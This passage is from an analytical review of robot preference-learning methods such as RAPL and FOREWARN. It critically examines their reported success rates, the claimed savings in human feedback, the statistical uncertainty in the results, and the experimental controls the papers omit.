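4. The same model reads the user's instruction and the six descriptions, and picks a plan.

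A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task in the way the instruction required. Wu and colleagues then changed the instructions so that the behaviour they had previously wanted became wrong. Under the new instructions, the cup's handle was covered in oil, the bag had to be held as securely as possible, and the fork needed the largest possible contact area.

| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, changed | Bag, changed | Fork, changed |
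|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| FOREWARN | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fixed classifier | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Vision-language model without descriptions | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The fixed classifier was a small network trained to label predicted outcomes as good or bad under the original instructions. It matched FOREWARN until the instructions changed, then did worse than the policy alone because it kept rejecting plans that had become correct. The vision-language model also lost most of its advantage when it had to choose directly from the predictions, so describing the outcomes in words seems to have been essential. Wu and colleagues state that each figure comes from 20 trials, but their margins of error are consistent with 10. Small differences in the table could easily be chance, but the classifier's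 drop in performance is too large for that.

A preference trained into the policy's weights would probably have the same weakness as the classifier, though nobody has tested a policy fine-tuned with RAPL on a changed instruction. The diffusion policy receives only images, so it cannot respond to a warning about oil. If fine-tuning teaches it to lift the cup by the handle in 80% of runs, it can satisfy the new instruction in at most 20%. The user would have to provide new rankings and fine-tune it again. Fine-tuning might also make FOREWARN less useful, because the policy would generate the plans needed for the new instruction less often.

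FOREWARN's flexibility took considerable human effort. For each task, Wu and colleagues collected 250 robot runs in addition to the 100 demonstrations, and wrote descriptions of the robot's behavior by hand. They had to fine-tune the vision-language model because GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, described only 52% of cup and bag runs correctly, even when it saw real images of them. The fine-tuned model got 82% right from predicted outcomes. Vision-language models have improved greatly since then, so a new version might need fewer descriptions, but the world model would still have to learn from robot runs. The world model's inaccurate predictions caused most of the system's failures.

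Choosing among plans also took 3.7 seconds per decision, while a fine-tuned policy needs no extra time. Fine-tuning seems better for a preference that rarely changes, such as keeping fingers out of drinking water. Choosing among plans makes more sense when the right behaviour depends on the situation.

FOREWARN can only choose among the plans the policy generates, so it can't help if none is suitable. Training the policy on preferences can sometimes extend what the robot can do. In *PrefPI* (2026), a policy that could barely throw an object threw it much farther after 14 rounds of preference-guided training.

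### Preference tuning of generalist policies

Many laboratories now work with vision-language-action models, large policies that take a written instruction along with camera images and can perform many tasks. After the initial training, they usually fine-tune these models on demonstrations, and often then apply reinforcement learning. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) treats these as the two main ways to adapt such a model, and *Qwen-VLA* (2026) uses both, with rewards for completing tasks in simulation. A reward for success alone is no higher when the robot holds a chip bag by its edges. Researchers also apply preference optimization to these models, but often for general qualities: smoother movement in *SmoothVLA* (2026), and closer attention to the camera images in *VISTA* (2026). *SmoothVLA* still lists the cost of collecting good human preferences among the main obstacles, more than a year after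 Tian's group set out to reduce it. Tuning a generalist policy to one person's wishes is not yet a standard step, although *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) now provides a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation.

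## How much human feedback the method saves

The claim of five times less feedback comes from the real-robot tests, where 20 rankings per task did about as well as 100. Those tests were small, and RAPL always had 20 rankings. Tian's group varied that number only in simulation, so the simulated results best show how RAPL's performance depends on the amount of feedback.

### Results in simulation

The simulated tests compare rewards, not complete visuomotor policies. A program ranked the videos by their true reward. The policies received the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so only the reward had to work from images. Tian and colleagues chose this setup so that poor vision in the policy couldn't explain a failure. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task with a high true reward, so pushing the objects to the goal one at a time didn't count if the user wanted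 them moved together.

The first tests were in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world where a robot pushes shapes to a goal. With 150 rankings, policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time when they had to avoid a forbidden zone and about 60% when they had to keep objects together. Policies trained on the true reward did about equally well but learned more slowly. In the avoidance task, they needed 100 rounds of training to reach 70% success, while RAPL's policies needed 10. The true reward in that task drops suddenly when an object comes too close to the forbidden zone, and RAPL's reward may have given smoother guidance. Predicting the reward directly was also competitive with RAPL in X-Magical.

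The gap between RAPL and the other learned rewards was much larger on the simulated Franka arm. RAPL again matched the true reward in the grouping task, with about 70% success, and reached about 65% in the clutter task. The other learned rewards stayed near or below 10% in both tasks.

Tian and colleagues then repeated the Franka grouping test with fewer rankings:

| Rankings used by RAPL | Success rate |
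|---|---|
| 150 | about 70% |
| 100 | about 65% |
| 50 | about 58% |
| 25 | about 45% |

The untuned ImageNet encoder differs from RAPL only in using no rankings, so it can serve as the zero-ranking point on this curve. Its policies succeeded at most about 10% of the time. The first 25 rankings therefore added about 35 percentage points, and the next 125 added about 25.

Both RAPL papers also state that the method outperforms direct reward prediction by 75% with half the data. This refers to the same grouping task, where RAPL used 150 rankings and direct prediction used 300. The 75% can't be in percentage points, since RAPL's success rate was only about 70%. It could mean that RAPL succeeded 1.75 times as often, which would put direct prediction at about 40%, or that direct prediction's success rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, which would put it at about 18%. The second reading fits better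 with the papers' remark that the extra rankings improved direct prediction slightly.

On either reading, RAPL did better with 25 rankings than direct prediction did with 300, a twelvefold saving. This result is stronger than the papers' headline claim, but it comes from a single task and error-free rankings.

The size of such a saving depends heavily on the task, and the same method can look several times more efficient on one task and a hundred times more efficient on another. Luu and colleagues measured this more fully for VOTP, their method that leaves the encoder unchanged. They trained VOTP and two rivals on between 5 and 1,000 labels, depending on the task, to find how many each needed to match a policy trained on the task's own reward. An ordinary reward model needed roughly 50 to 100 labels for simulated walking robots but around 1,000 for tabletop tasks. VOTP needed fewer labels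 than its rivals in all but one case, and with only ten it outperformed the policy trained on the task's own reward at opening a door.

Program-generated labels are also not always easier to learn from than human ones. Luu and colleagues used human labels for one of the walking tasks because none of the methods had worked with the program's labels, even with a large number of them.

### The real-robot test

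The real-arm experiments tested each policy in 15 set-ups with random starting positions for the objects and the robot. In each set-up, the robot carried out the most likely of the policy's sampled plans, and the user graded the behaviour as good or bad. The alignment score is the share of good grades.

| Policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
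| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Hand-labelled baseline | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Direct reward prediction | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct reward prediction | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Transport with TCC encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Transport with MVP encoder | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Transport with R3M encoder | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

RAPL is best compared with direct reward prediction from 20 rankings, because both learned from the same 20. RAPL raised the average from 0.27 to 0.67, while direct prediction left it unchanged. Rewards from the three encoders that had not learned from rankings were also used to produce rankings for fine-tuning, but the gains were much smaller or absent, so another round of training alone can't explain RAPL's gain. With R3M, the policy did worse than before on the fork and the bag.

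Executing only the most likely plan can make a small change in the policy look large. Suppose that in one set-up 40% of the plans grip the cup's rim, 35% grip the handle and the rest do something else. The robot will grip the rim. If fine-tuning swaps the first two figures, the robot will grip the handle, and the grade will change from bad to good although most of the plans are still ones the user doesn't want. The grade is still a fair measure of what the user would see, but the scores might not hold for a robot that executes the first plan it draws.

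The fork task was the only one where RAPL scored below the hand-labelled baseline, and it was also the one with two separate preferences. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object to overall rankings because it isn't clear which run to prefer when one is faster and the other is safer. They let people name the qualities they care about and compare two runs on each quality separately. Across four real and two simulated tasks, policies trained this way beat methods based on success labels or overall preferences by 38 percentage points.

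Their method asks for more answers per pair of videos but no extra robot runs, so the added detail may be cheap.

### Where the factor of five comes from

The factor of five compares RAPL's 20 human rankings with the 100 used for the hand-labelled baseline. Both policies averaged 0.67, so on these numbers RAPL matched the baseline with a fifth of the rankings. However, the comparison has several weaknesses.

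The two policies trained on different amounts of data. DPO trained directly on the 100 hand-made rankings, while RAPL's policy trained on 200 synthetic ones. This difference is by design, but nobody knows whether the hand-labelled baseline needed all 100. If DPO had already reached 0.67 with 40 hand-made rankings, the saving would be twofold. To find out, Tian's group would have had to train the baseline on several smaller sets, as they did for RAPL in simulation.

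The unit of feedback is also unclear. The 2024 paper uses the word "rankings" for both RAPL's feedback and the hand-made feedback, but doesn't give the number of videos in each hand-made ranking. Each of RAPL's 20 rankings orders three videos, which gives three pairwise judgements per ranking and 60 in total. DPO needs only pairs, so the 100 hand-made rankings could be single pairs. If they were, RAPL used 60 judgements instead of 100, a reduction by a factor of 1.7. If the hand-made rankings also covered three videos each, the factor is still five.

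According to the paper, the end-user supplied the 20 rankings and graded the results, while the researchers labelled the 100 themselves. If these were different people, the hand-labelled policy was trained on one person's preferences and graded by another, which would put it at a disadvantage.

The comparison does not establish the paper's conclusion that RAPL needs "5x less human preference data than prior methods". Tian's group tested the relevant earlier method, direct reward prediction, with 20 and 60 rankings, at most three times RAPL's number. With 60 it averaged 0.50, which suggests that it needs more than three times as many rankings as RAPL to catch up, but the factor could be four or forty. Its results also varied by task. On the cup, 60 rankings brought it to 0.7, close to RAPL's 0.8, while on the bag they made no difference.

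In lecture slides, Tian also reports that RAPL's alignment scores are on average twice those of the baselines for the same human effort. This is supported by the table, where RAPL's average is 2.5 times that of direct prediction with 20 rankings and 1.8 times that of the best off-the-shelf encoders. Tian also claims that RAPL requires "10x less human budget" to achieve high alignment in robot manipulation, but the slides give no basis for this number, and the real-robot tests include no comparison in which the number of human rankings differs tenfold.

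The method saves a modest amount of working time on a single task. At the laboratory's rate of about 200 rankings a day, 80 fewer rankings would save a little over three hours, and probably less because the synthetic rankings still need robot runs. Every policy also started from 100 demonstrations, which RAPL does not reduce. The saving would matter more for a user with many tasks or changing preferences.

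### How much could be chance

Each task had only 15 graded runs, so luck could change a score a lot. On the cup task, RAPL scored 0.8, or 12 good runs out of 15, while the reference policy had 3. The 95% intervals, roughly the ranges of underlying rates that fit these results, are 0.55 to 0.93 for RAPL and 0.07 to 0.45 for the reference policy. They don't overlap, so fine-tuning with RAPL clearly helped on the cup task.

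The results on the other two tasks are less certain. On the fork task, RAPL's success rate of 0.5 means 7 or 8 successful runs out of 15, against 3 for the reference policy. On the bag task, RAPL had 10 or 11, against 6. Two equally good policies would differ this much fairly often by chance. The evidence is stronger when the three tasks are combined. RAPL then has about 30 successful runs out of 45, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.79 for the success rate, and the reference policy has 12, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.41. Combining the results treats three different tasks as one, but the difference is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

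The comparisons behind the claimed saving are much weaker. RAPL beat the hand-labelled baseline by one or two runs in each of the cup and bag tasks. Their averages are equal, but the true averages could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction, so the policies may not be equally good. Direct reward prediction with 60 rankings had 22 or 23 good runs out of 45, and its interval of about 0.35 to 0.65 overlaps with RAPL's. The tests therefore support the claim that RAPL makes better use of 20 rankings than direct prediction does, but they can't establish how many more rankings direct prediction would need to match RAPL.

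These intervals cover only chance variation in the test runs. The paper gives one score per method and task, with no repeated training, so readers can't tell how much the result would change with another 20 rankings from the same user. With so few rankings, the change could be large. If one run in five was good, as the reference policy's cup score suggests, then about half of all random sets of three videos would contain no good run. A ranking of three bad runs can still be informative, but the encoder can't learn from it what the user wants. The even spread of good and bad videos avoided this problem in simulation, but Tian's group doesn't explain in the 2024 paper how it picked the videos for the real user.

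### Missing controls

The most important missing test is DPO on the 20 human rankings alone. Without it, we can't tell how much the learned reward contributes. A result from Vatsa and colleagues suggests that DPO could have done well without the learned reward. They used RoDiF, their variant of DPO, to fine-tune a simulated robot that pushes two blocks to their targets. With ten pairs of good and bad runs and no learned reward, they raised the share of runs that followed the preferred pattern from about 20% to 76%.

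That was an easier case than a chip bag because the policy received the positions of the blocks instead of images, and the two patterns were easy to tell apart. RoDiF did less well when the robot had to sort blocks in a particular order. The preferred behaviour rose only from 23% to 38%, even with the full set of labels. So 20 rankings might have been enough for the cup task but not for the fork task.

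The accuracy of the synthetic rankings is also not reported. A person could have checked a sample of the 200 in a few hours at most, since the videos already existed. If the reward got 95% of them right, that would explain RAPL's high scores, whereas 65% would make the scores surprising, and luck or the choice of the most likely plan would become a more plausible explanation.

The paper also omits details about the grading. It refers to a single "end-user" but doesn't state how many people took part or whether they belonged to the research team. It also doesn't mention blinding, where the user grades each run without knowing which policy produced it. Blinding matters more for judgments such as whether a fork landed gently enough than for obvious ones such as whether the gripper touched the inside of a cup.

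The single verdict of good or bad also combines whether the robot finished the task with whether it did so in the preferred way. Vatsa and colleagues measured these separately in their block-pushing task, where fine-tuning greatly increased the preferred behaviour but left the success rate roughly unchanged, between 50% and 60%. The alignment scores for the cup, fork and bag don't show whether RAPL made the robot finish the task more often, act in the preferred way more often, or both.

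No other group seems to have published a replication of the real-robot results. Later researchers, including Luu and colleagues, have more often cited the work than tested it. The closest thing to published criticism is the finding that transport rewards ignore the order of events, which concerns how the reward works, not how much feedback the method saves.

Each policy in the real-robot tests also could do only one task, so the tests couldn't reveal the problems raised by a vision-language-action model that can do hundreds. Twenty rankings about handling a chip bag might change how such a model holds a loaf of bread, which the user may or may not want, or might damage unrelated skills.
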